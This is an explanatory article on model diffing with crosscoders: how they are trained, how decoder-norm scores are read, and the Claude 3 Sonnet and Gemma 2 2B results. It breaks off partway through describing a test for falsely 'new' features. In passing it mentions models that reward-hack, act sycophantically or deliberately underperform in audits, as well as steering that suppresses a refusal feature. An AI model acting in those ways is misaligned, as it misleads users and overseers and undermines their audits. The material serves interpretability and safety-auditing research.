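# Model diffing with crosscoders: finding what fine-tuning changes inside a network, and whether that can show two models are the same agent

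## Fine-tuning, features and what a model diff compares

Model diffing compares the internal representations of two neural networks, usually a language model before and after further training, to find which concepts the later model has gained, lost or kept. It matters to AI safety because developers often release new models as refinements of old ones, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that it often remains unclear what such a refinement has changed. The crosscoder, a tool that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, makes the comparison by learning a single list of concepts for both models at once. The comparison is also relevant to the more philosophical question of whether a model is still the same agent after further training.

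A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which gives it its general knowledge. Fine-tuning is any training that comes afterwards, for example on conversations, human ratings of answers or a narrow set of documents. The "base model" is the model before a round of fine-tuning and the "fine-tuned model" is the result, so a base model may itself be a chat model. Fine-tuning makes a model useful as an assistant. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that many worrying behaviours also arise during fine-tuning, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the way training scores the model).

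### Activations, features and dictionaries

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP transforms the information already at the token. After any given layer, the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus the updates from all layers so far. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google often used in this research, has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 numbers.

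A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations instead. A feature is a concept that the network represents. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction, and that the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

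There also seem to be far more features than dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents them all by giving features directions that overlap slightly, which works because only a few features are active at any moment. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through an example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active, the values along the other two directions are negative, so setting negative values to zero recovers the active feature exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, but it motivates most of the tools below.

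A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength f for each entry, with most strengths at zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that entry's direction d and adds up the results:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the squared distance between h and this sum. The standard version also penalises the total of the strengths, so that the SAE learns to use few entries at a time. Each entry is called a latent, its direction is a decoder vector, and the part of h that the sum misses is the reconstruction error. Researchers name a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active. "Latent" and "feature" are separate terms because a latent is the SAE's estimate of a feature, and the estimate can be wrong.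 Several latents may each capture part of one concept, and some latents never activate.

A toy example shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations have only three numbers, and two latents are active on some token. Latent A, for cookery, has the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 3. Latent B, for refusing a request, has the decoder vector (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 2. The activation is then

3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 3.6, 1.6).

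Because the two directions overlap, measuring how far the activation extends along A gives 3.96 instead of 3, and the encoder has to correct for B's contribution. Now suppose that (1.8, 3.6, 1.6) comes from the fine-tuned model and that the base model's activation on the same token is (1.8, 2.4, 0), which is A alone at strength 3. Comparing the raw vectors shows only that two of the three numbers went up. A model diff is meant to describe the change in terms of latents: the fine-tuned model still represents cookery just as strongly and now represents refusal as well.

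To test whether the refusal latent affects what the model writes, researchers use steering. They add or subtract a direction in the activations while the model runs and watch how its behaviour changes. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a feature for refusing copyrighted material in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Suppressing the feature made the model try to produce song lyrics it would otherwise withhold, while amplifying it made the model decline, on copyright grounds, to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Such a result is good evidence of causal influence, but Barez and colleagues warn that an added vector may disturb several features at once, so successful steering does not by itself explain the mechanism.

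Patching means replacing one activation with another, perhaps from a different prompt or from the second model, and recording how the output changes. Researchers often measure the size of an effect with KL divergence, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities, p and q, by summing p × log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two sets match, and it grows when tokens that are likely under p have low probability under q.

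All of these methods need to be tested on models whose fine-tuned behaviour is already known. Researchers create such models, called model organisms, by deliberately fine-tuning a model to have a particular behaviour. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested their method on ten model organisms. Some had learned invented facts from synthetic documents, and some played a word-guessing game with a taboo word. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data.

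### Reviewing the change instead of the whole

The term "model diffing" comes from software. When a programmer updates a large program, a "diff" tool lists the changed lines so that a reviewer can read only those. In Anthropic's example, 50 lines change in a program of a million. If the old version was sound, most of the new risk should be in those 50 lines. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, hoped that safety audits could likewise review only how a new model differs from one already deployed.

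The 2024 note tentatively credits OpenAI's Clarity team with first posing the problem, in 2018. Chris Olah, who led that team, co-wrote the note, so the attribution comes partly from someone who was there. An early public description appears in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a forum post that the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah. Hubinger defines model diffing as a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, and suggests that an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training. The post also describes an "auditing game", a forerunner of today's model organisms. One researcher tampers with an image classifier, for instance so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another has to work out the change using interpretability tools, without looking at the errors.

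The software analogy is imperfect because a reviewer can understand lines of program text but not a network's individual weights. Fine-tuning can also change a great many weights slightly, so a list of the changes would be long and unreadable. A useful diff needs a unit that a reviewer can interpret and that is the same in both models. Training a separate SAE on each model would produce two dictionaries that the researcher would then have to match. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models, in which each feature has a separate decoder vector for each model.

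Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand latents were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the others were shared. The exclusive latents made up under one per cent of the dictionary, which looks much like the short list of changed lines in a code diff. However, the researchers could not readily interpret most of these latents, and they asked readers to treat the note like something shared at a lab meeting. Later work also found that the training method can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

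Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that fine-tuning's changes should be limited in scope, because it typically uses far less computing power than pretraining, which builds the model's general knowledge and machinery. Explaining those changes could then be much easier than explaining the whole model. Kocher and colleagues start from the same premise and suppose that fine-tuning mostly reweights behaviours the model already has. There is some evidence for this, but Minder and colleagues say that it is not conclusive. The argument is also weaker when developers use a larger share of their computing power for fine-tuning. And a small change inside a network can greatly change what it does, since a single new feature that switches off refusals could matter more than a thousand others.

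A diff could also give auditors somewhere to start, even if its list of differences is long. People write safety tests for risks that somebody has already imagined, and searching for other problems without a lead is hard. Kocher and colleagues cite two auditing exercises that show this. In one, teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases, and some failed even after tens of researcher-hours. In the other, auditors had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming and on which tasks, and they classified one of the five correctly. A diff still depends on the text chosen for it, because a crosscoder learns from activations on that text, and a feature that is never active there will not appear in the results. Auditors would also have to sort through what the diff finds. Anthropic warns that a single diff can turn up thousands of features, of which perhaps only a small fraction correspond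 to a real risk.

### Why a similarity score is not a diff

Researchers were comparing networks long before crosscoders, mostly with similarity scores. They run the same prompts through two models, collect the activations and calculate how alike the two sets are. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which inputs each model places close together and which it places far apart. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) computes CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and one of its summaries averages the results into a single score for the pair.

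Such a number takes little compute and is often informative. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports CKA layer by layer between pretrained models and their fine-tuned versions, where a score of 1 means that fine-tuning left the layer's representation unchanged. Across four models and all the tasks, the later layers changed most. An auditor can learn from this how much changed and roughly where, but not whether the changes in the later layers gave the model a new ground for refusing requests or a tendency to use bullet points.

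The score also depends on which differences the measure ignores. CKA ignores rotation, so if fine-tuning turned every direction in the same way and kept the arrangement intact, CKA would show no change. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a similar case. It compares a base model's representations of eight properties with those of the instruction-tuned version while the latter processes text it generated itself. Cosine similarity, which measures whether two directions agree, was negative for all eight, between −0.06 and −0.38, but CKA was at least 0.79 for six of them. The internal arrangement of the representations mostly stayed the same, but their directions no longer lined up.

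Barez and colleagues distinguish model diffing from work on similarity by its purpose. Researchers studying similarity have mainly asked whether independently trained networks end up with similar representations. Model diffing is the search for particular features or circuits (groups of components that jointly carry out a computation) that only one model has, or that both models have but use differently.

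### The same agent or a new one

Suppose a regulator orders a developer to shut down a model, and the developer fine-tunes it for a week and offers the result under another name. Whether the order still applies may depend on whether the fine-tuned model is the same agent. Behavioural tests can't fully answer this because they sample only some situations. Barez and colleagues observe that such tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Two models might agree on every test prompt and diverge on a trigger that nobody tried. They might also sound quite different and still pursue the same ends. Comparing internals could help, since the mechanisms that determine which outcomes a model pursues might survive fine-tuning even if its manner changes, or change while its manner stays the same. A diff could provide evidence about whether those mechanisms survived,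 but deciding how much of them has to survive for the order to carry over requires a separate rule about what counts as the same agent.

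## Training a crosscoder on a base model and its fine-tuned version

A crosscoder works like a sparse autoencoder but takes activations from two models. A researcher runs the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model and records both activations at the same layer for every token. The crosscoder converts each pair of activations into one list of latent strengths, then rebuilds each activation separately from that list. Training adjusts the crosscoder, but not the two language models, until both reconstructions closely match the originals with only a few latents active on each token.

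### One set of strengths, two sets of directions

Write h for the base model's activation on a token and h′ for the fine-tuned model's activation on the same token. In the form that Minder and colleagues use, the strength of latent j is

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · h + e′ⱼ · h′ + bⱼ).

The vectors eⱼ and e′ⱼ are the latent's encoder vectors, one for each model. The dot is a dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The constant bⱼ shifts the total up or down, and ReLU turns any negative total into zero, which is why most latents are inactive on most tokens. The two reconstructions are

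ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c

ĥ′ = f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + f₃d′₃ + … + c′.

Each latent has a decoder vector dⱼ for the base model and another, d′ⱼ, for the fine-tuned model. The vectors c and c′ hold the part that is constant across each model's activations, so no latent has to represent it. The strengths f₁, f₂ and so on are the same in both lines.

A crosscoder can reproduce both activations from the earlier toy example exactly with two latents. The cookery latent has strength 3 and the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) in both models. The refusal latent has strength 2, the decoder vector (0, 0.6, 0.8) in the fine-tuned model and (0, 0, 0) in the base model. The base reconstruction is then

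3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 0) = (1.8, 2.4, 0),

and the fine-tuned reconstruction is

3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 3.6, 1.6).

The encoder can compute the refusal latent's strength by using (0, 0.6, 0.8) as its vector for the fine-tuned model and the negative of that vector for the base model. The fine-tuned model contributes 3.44 and the base model contributes −1.44, for a total of 2. The 1.44 comes from the overlap between refusal and cookery, and it cancels because cookery is equally strong in both models.

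Because both models share each latent's strengths, a crosscoder matches features that are active on the same data, even when their directions differ. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with an older method that matched features across a model's layers when they had the same direction. A single crosscoder latent therefore cannot describe a concept that the two models use on different occasions. If both models represented refusal with the same direction but only the fine-tuned model did so on medical questions, the crosscoder would need an extra latent for the medical cases. That latent would look like a new concept, even though the base model already represented refusal.

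A crosscoder can be trained on more than two models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a training method in which a student model generates text and learns from a teacher model's predictions on it. Its crosscoders cover the student before training, the student afterwards and the teacher at once, with all three processing the same sequences. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes.

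### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Training minimises the average over tokens of

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ × [f₁(‖d₁‖ + ‖d′₁‖) + f₂(‖d₂‖ + ‖d′₂‖) + …].

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) give this two-model loss in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic. The double bars mean the length, or norm, of a vector. The first two terms are the squared reconstruction errors. The rest is the sparsity penalty, to which each active latent adds λ times its strength times the sum of its two decoder vectors' lengths. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger value means fewer active latents and worse reconstructions. In the toy example, the penalty is λ × [3 × (1 + 1) + 2 × (0 + 1)], or 8λ. Researchers call this an L1 penalty and a crosscoder with this loss an L1 crosscoder.

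The penalty includes the decoder lengths partly to keep training from making decoder vectors ever longer. Doubling a decoder vector and halving the latent's strength leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but it would lower a penalty based on strength alone. Anthropic's earlier sparse autoencoders avoided this by fixing every decoder vector at length one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) dropped that rule and instead weighted each strength by the decoder length, which the team considered the most important change in its new training recipe.

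The loss above adds the norms of a latent's two decoder vectors. An alternative is to join the vectors end to end and take the norm of the result, as an ordinary SAE would if it treated the two activations as one. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and a decoder vector of length 1 in each model. The sparsity penalty for one shared latent is 1 + 1 = 2 under the sum and √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, under the joint norm. Splitting the concept into two exclusive latents, one for each model, gives a total penalty of 2 under either rule. The joint norm therefore makes the penalty almost 30 per cent lower for merging, even when the two models' concepts match only loosely. The sum gives no such reduction, which leaves room for exclusive latents.

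The two rules also treat small decoder vectors differently. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. Shrinking the base vector to zero lowers the sum by 0.1 but the joint norm by only about 0.005. The sum therefore pushes a nearly unused decoder vector to zero, where a researcher can spot it, while the joint norm barely pushes it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joint norm does not produce exclusive features. Lindsey and colleagues add that it gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the total number of active latents, so it may suit projects that don't need exclusive features.

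The penalty can also make a latent look exclusive to one model when its concept is shared. It can shrink the base decoder vector to zero for a concept that the base model represents, but more weakly. Training may also split a shared concept into two exclusive latents, because one shared latent and two exclusive ones tie at a penalty of 2. These false exclusives led later researchers to try BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and instead keeps a fixed average number of the strongest latents.

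Some methods called crosscoders use a different loss. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes one that penalises only the latents' strengths. A shared latent of strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty and a pair of exclusive latents adds 2, so merging the pair halves the penalty. Finding few exclusive latents with such a crosscoder is therefore weak evidence of what an L1 crosscoder would have found. Anthropic has also changed its loss. Its *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a recipe for SAEs and crosscoders in which a latent activates only above a learned threshold, and the penalty levels off for strong latents instead of growing in proportion to their strength.

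### Choices in setting up a run

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outside researchers work with open models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) published *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* in the same month as the original note. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version and released the trained crosscoder and the code. Their settings illustrate the decisions a researcher has to make.

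Most researchers choose a middle layer. Kissane and colleagues took activations at the input to layer 14 of 26, counting from zero. Minder and colleagues used the output of layer 13, which is the same place. The crosscoders in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* use block 14 of 28 and block 18 of 36. Kassem and colleagues justify this choice by citing earlier work that found the richest representations in intermediate layers. But the CKA scores in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* showed the largest changes in later layers, and a crosscoder on the middle layer can't show a change that first arises after it.

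The size of the dictionary is usually a multiple of the length of an activation, called the expansion factor. Kissane and colleagues used a factor of about 7, which gave 16,384 latents for Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Minder and colleagues used a factor of 32, or 73,728 latents. Kassem and colleagues mostly used a factor of 5 and got comparable results with 32, but they were using a modified crosscoder to look for the effects of narrow fine-tuning. A small dictionary takes less compute to train and less time to inspect, but it has less room for rare concepts, and latents for shared concepts compete with exclusive ones for that room.

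The training text normally combines general web text with conversations. Kissane and colleagues used 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a general text collection, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million chatbot conversations. General text covers the wide range of concepts that both models have, and conversations bring out the behaviour that chat-tuning was meant to change. The mix affects the result, though perhaps less than one would expect. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained on pretraining text alone, the number of exclusive features fell by only about 20 per cent. Kassem and colleagues also add the fine-tuning data when they have it, but report that leaving it out does not qualitatively change their results, which matters for outside auditors because they often won't have that data.

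A chat model expects special marker tokens, known as a chat template, that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The base model has seen few or none of these in context, and Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's official template often "breaks" it. Using the template only for the chat model would mean that the two models processed different tokens, so the team used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels for both, though they suspected that some chat-specific features are active mainly on the special tokens. Minder and colleagues used the template and found that many of their chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens. For Llama 3, they replaced some template tokens with ordinary ones, such as a run of line breaks, because the base and chat models had very different embeddings for them (the vectors with which a model starts processing a token).

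Activations also need rescaling, because if one model's activations are longer, its errors are larger and dominate the loss. The code in *crosscoder model diff replication* scales each model's activations separately so that their average length is the square root of the number of dimensions, which gives a length of 48 for Gemma 2 2B. Anyone who analyses the finished crosscoder has to apply the same scaling. Kissane and colleagues also dropped the first token of every sequence, which marks the start of the text, because its activation tends to be unusually long and might destabilise training or waste latents.

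The crosscoder starts with random decoder vectors of length 0.08, and each encoder vector starts as a copy of the matching decoder vector. Training on 400 million tokens in batches of 4,096 takes nearly 98,000 steps. The penalty weight λ rises from zero to 2 over the first 5 per cent of the steps, and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20 per cent. Kissane and colleagues chose these values from experience with SAEs and did not tune them systematically. The starting length needs more careful tuning, because Minder and colleagues found it crucial for training to converge. They used 0.05 for their L1 crosscoder and 1.0 for the BatchTopK version.

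For a small model, all this takes a modest amount of compute. The replication's crosscoder has about 151 million weights. Its code keeps a shuffled buffer of activations from roughly half a million tokens and refills it once half is used, so it doesn't have to store every activation. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues estimate that collecting the activations takes eight hours per model on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, and that training each crosscoder takes ten hours on an older A100. Their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B took roughly two and a half to three times as much compute.

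### Reading lengths and angles

After training, the researcher compares the two decoder vectors of each latent. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm, the fine-tuned model's share of the total length:

relative decoder norm = ‖d′ⱼ‖ / (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖).

A value near 0 means the latent contributes almost nothing to the fine-tuned model's reconstruction, so it is base-only. A value near 1 means it is fine-tuned-only, and a value around 0.5 means it contributes about equally to both. In the toy example, the cookery latent scores 0.5 and the refusal latent scores 1. In the replication, every decoder vector starts with the same length, so all latents start at exactly 0.5 and any exclusive latent is a result of training.

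The measure is a rule of thumb. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) calls it noisy and notes that many of the latents flagged as belonging to one model correspond to shared concepts. The midpoint can also shift. Minder and colleagues found that activations were longer in Gemma's chat model, which moved the whole distribution towards the chat end. If one model's activations were 10 per cent longer throughout, a perfectly shared latent would score 0.52 rather than 0.5.

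For shared latents, the angle between the two decoder vectors can also indicate whether fine-tuning changed how the model represents a concept. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors have the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A shared latent with a cosine near 1 probably stands for a concept that both models represent in the same way. A low or negative cosine means that the latent is active on the same text in both models but adds a different direction in each. Later layers respond to directions, so they may process the concept differently after fine-tuning. A diff that counted only exclusive latents would miss this change. The cosine means little for exclusive latents, because one of the vectors is close to zero and its direction is mostly noise.

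Most shared latents have closely aligned directions in the two models. In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained, 90 per cent had a cosine above 0.9. Their crosscoder started with identical weights for both models, which may have helped. The replication's code instead starts each model with its own random directions, which are almost at right angles to each other in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Kissane and colleagues still found that the vast majority of shared latents ended up highly aligned, so the alignment there must have come from the activations.

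### The first diff, on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues ran the first such experiment in October 2024, comparing Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. The crosscoder's million latents fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm. Each model had four to five thousand exclusive latents, and nearly all the rest were shared.

Some of the exclusive latents made sense. Several base-only ones were active on conversations between a human and an assistant that differ from the kind Claude learns to have, including one that responded to dialogues with a smartphone assistant. A natural interpretation is that fine-tuning replaced the base model's existing ideas of how assistants talk. But Lindsey and colleagues say they cherry-picked these examples from a set that was mostly hard to interpret. Starting from particular tokens of interest and looking at which latents were active there worked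 better, and often revealed clear concepts.

Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models, which suggests that they play the same role in both. For a few thousand, the two vectors had a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way, but did not investigate further. This group was about as large as either set of exclusive latents, so it could account for much of what fine-tuning changed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later looked at poorly aligned latents in smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. Many were active in specific contexts, often on a single token, which makes them easier to label than most exclusive latents.

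The near-equal numbers on the two sides are odd, because there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove as many concepts as it adds. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding this balance in Anthropic's models. The method does not force it, since the crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions when they tested it on artificial activations with a known number of exclusive features. They could reproduce the balance by giving both artificial models the same concepts but letting some of them be active at different times in each. The crosscoder then split those concepts into matching exclusive latents. They think this may explain at least part of the balance in real models. If so, some of the thousands of "new" and "lost" features in Claude 3 Sonnet were concepts that both models had but that were active at different times in each.

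### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Kissane and colleagues found the same three groups in a much smaller model, which makes it unlikely that the pattern was unique to Claude. They found about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model, a less even split than in the Claude diff. They did not know whether the imbalance came from Gemma or from their training set-up. As in the Claude diff, a few shared latents had very low or negative cosines.

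They inspected only a handful of latents and picked out the most interesting. One chat-specific latent seemed to activate at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant replies. One base-specific latent seemed to activate where the assistant begins its response. Shared latents looked much like those of an ordinary SAE. For example, one activated at the end of acronyms in parentheses and made a closing parenthesis more likely in both models.

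The base-specific latent might suggest that fine-tuning deleted an outdated idea of the assistant. A reader commenting on the post by Kissane and colleagues suggested instead that fine-tuning might have made the feature active all the time. Its contribution would then be constant, and crosscoder training would move it into the constant vector c′, where it incurs no penalty. The latent would look base-only even though the concept was always present in the fine-tuned model.

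On average, 81 latents were active on a token, and together they explained 77.9 per cent of the variance in the base model's activations and 77.6 per cent in the chat model's. The dictionary therefore missed over a fifth of the variance, and the diff cannot detect any difference located there. More recent crosscoders are often no better by this measure. Those in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* explain about 76 per cent in one set of experiments, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) accepts a crosscoder if it explains more than 75 per cent.

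Kissane and colleagues also replaced the models' real activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. They report that the reconstructions recover about 95 per cent of the prediction loss, relative to a baseline in which the activation is set to zero. That baseline predicts text so badly that a high percentage is easy to reach. The prediction loss still rose by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model, which means that the probability each model assigned to the correct next token fell, on a geometric average, to a little over 60 per cent of its former value. The test used only 40 sequences.

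Minder and colleagues later analysed the same crosscoder alongside their own L1 crosscoder for the same two models and the same layer.

| | Kissane and colleagues | Minder and colleagues, L1 version |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,384 | 73,728 |
| Conversation format | Plain speaker labels | Gemma's chat template |
| Average active latents per token | 81 | 101 |
| Variance explained, base / chat | 77.9% / 77.6% | 83.6% / 84.9% |
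| Base-only latents, by Minder's cut-offs | 98 | 1,437 |
| Chat-only latents, by Minder's cut-offs | 265 | 3,176 |

By the same cut-offs, chat-only latents make up 1.6 per cent of the smaller dictionary and 4.3 per cent of the larger one. Minder and colleagues suggest that the template and dictionary size may explain the difference. Both dictionaries compare the same two language models, so the number of exclusive latents depends partly on the researcher's set-up and is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changed.

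### Norm scales are not interchangeable

The replication's post gives about 225 chat-specific latents, while Minder and colleagues counted 265 in the same crosscoder. Papers differ in where they draw the line, and also in the scale on which they draw it. Minder and colleagues do not use the share of the total length. They define a relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ × [(‖d′ⱼ‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖dⱼ‖, ‖d′ⱼ‖) + 1].

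The relative norm difference is easy to confuse with the relative decoder norm, because both are 0 for a base-only latent, 0.5 when the two norms are equal, and 1 for a fine-tuned-only latent. They differ at other values. For example, a latent with a base norm of 0.2 and a fine-tuned norm of 1 has a relative decoder norm of 1/1.2, or 0.83, but a relative norm difference of ½ × (0.8 + 1), or 0.9. Kassem and colleagues use a third scale, the base model's share of the summed norms, which is 0.17 for the same latent.

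| Base norm | Fine-tuned norm | Fine-tuned model's share | Minder's Δ | Base model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.43 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-only when Δ is at least 0.9, so the base decoder vector can be up to a fifth as long as the chat one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require a share above 0.95, so the shorter vector can be only about a twentieth as long as the other. The definitions of "shared" differ even more. The replication's code accepts a share between 0.3 and 0.7, which lets one vector be more than twice as long as the other. Minder and colleagues accept Δ between 0.4 and 0.6, so the shorter vector must be at least four fifths as long as the longer. Latents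 that fall between these categories are not counted. The replication's crosscoder has 1,369 of them, several times as many as its exclusive latents.

The numbers can be inconsistent even within one paper. Minder and colleagues reverse the measure in their appendix tables of individual latents, so a chat-only latent for harmful requests is listed at 0.064 when the formula would give about 0.94. Kassem and colleagues print a formula that puts base-only latents at the right-hand end of the distribution, yet they take their candidates for fine-tuned behaviour from the right-hand tail. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* fits new cut-offs to the distribution in each run, so a latent with the same two decoder lengths might count as exclusive in one run and shared in another. The safest way to compare two results is to convert each cut-off into the ratio of the shorter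 decoder vector's length to the longer one's.

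## Checking whether a feature marked as new is really new

A latent can have a relative decoder norm of exactly 1, the strongest sign on that measure that it is specific to the fine-tuned model, and still represent a concept that the base model has. This is because the norm depends on the length of the base decoder vector, which training can make short even when the concept is present in the base model's activations. The L1 penalty can cause this error in two ways, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. They devised a test called latent scaling that detects both.

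### Complete shrinkage

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, but with strength 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. One latent covers the concept and is active with strength 1, and the penalty weight λ is 0.7. Training then looks for the decoder lengths, a for the base model and a′ for the chat model, that minimise

(0.3 − a)² + (1 − a′)² + 0.7 × (a + a′).

The two lengths do not affect each other, so the loss can be minimized over each one separately. For the chat model, the derivative is −2(1 − a′) + 0.7, which is zero at a′ = 0.65. The same calculation for the base model gives a = 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, but a length cannot be negative, so the best choice is a = 0. Raising a to 0.1 would reduce the squared error from 0.09 to 0.04 but add 0.07 to the penalty.

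The latent ends up with a decoder length of 0 for the base model and 0.65 for the chat model, so it looks chat-only. The concept is still present in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it there, so it becomes part of the reconstruction error.

In this example, the penalty subtracts 0.35 from every length and removes any component weaker than that. This can happen even when the two models differ only slightly. If the true strengths were 0.34 in the base model and 0.36 in the chat model, the lengths would be 0 and 0.01, and the latent would still look chat-only. A stricter cut-off on the norm would not help, because the false latent already has the highest possible score.

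### Latent decoupling

Latent decoupling comes from the tie in penalty between one shared latent and a base-only plus chat-only pair. The tie persists when the two models use the concept on partly different text. Suppose a concept comes up on 100 tokens. Both models represent it on 60 of them, only the chat model on another 20 and only the base model on the last 20, always with strength 1 and the same direction. Two dictionaries would reconstruct this perfectly:

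| | Latents | Total penalty | Activations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concept kept whole | One shared (60 tokens), one chat-only (20), one base-only (20) | (60 × 2 + 20 + 20) × λ = 160λ | 100 |
| Shared concept split | One chat-only (80 tokens), one base-only (80) | (80 + 80) × λ = 160λ | 160 |

The L1 penalty depends on total activation strength and decoder length, so the 60 extra activations in the split version don't increase it. The split version also uses one fewer latent. On 60 of the 80 tokens where its chat-only latent is active, the base model represents the same concept, and the base-only twin reconstructs it. The concept still seems absent from the base model because the chat-only latent has no base decoder vector.

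In a real crosscoder, several base latents may jointly reconstruct the concept a chat-only latent represents, rather than a single base latent matching it. This makes the duplication harder to spot by comparing decoder vectors.

### Latent scaling

Latent scaling takes the decoder vector d′ that a latent has for the fine-tuned model and measures how much of it the base model's activations contain. Write fᵢ for the latent's strength on token i and yᵢ for the vector to be explained on that token. The test finds the single number β that makes β × fᵢ × d′ the best approximation to yᵢ across all tokens, by minimising

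Σ ‖β fᵢ d′ − yᵢ‖² = β² ‖d′‖² Σ fᵢ² − 2β Σ fᵢ (yᵢ · d′) + Σ ‖yᵢ‖².

This is a quadratic in β. Setting its derivative to zero gives

β = Σ fᵢ (yᵢ · d′) / (‖d′‖² Σ fᵢ²).

Minder and colleagues explain the formula with a simplified case in which d′ has length 1, the latent is either off or active with strength 1, and the concept is either absent from y or present with a fixed strength. Then β is that fixed strength times the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. If the base model lacks the concept, β should therefore be near zero.

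The raw number is hard to judge alone because directions overlap and a real chat-specific latent can pick up some of another concept. The test therefore also fits the same vector d′ to the fine-tuned model and divides the base result by the fine-tuned result. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

To find out which of the two faults is responsible, Minder and colleagues calculate the ratio twice, with different choices of y:

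error ratio = β for the base model's error / β for the fine-tuned model's error

reconstruction ratio = β for the base model's reconstruction / β for the fine-tuned model's reconstruction.

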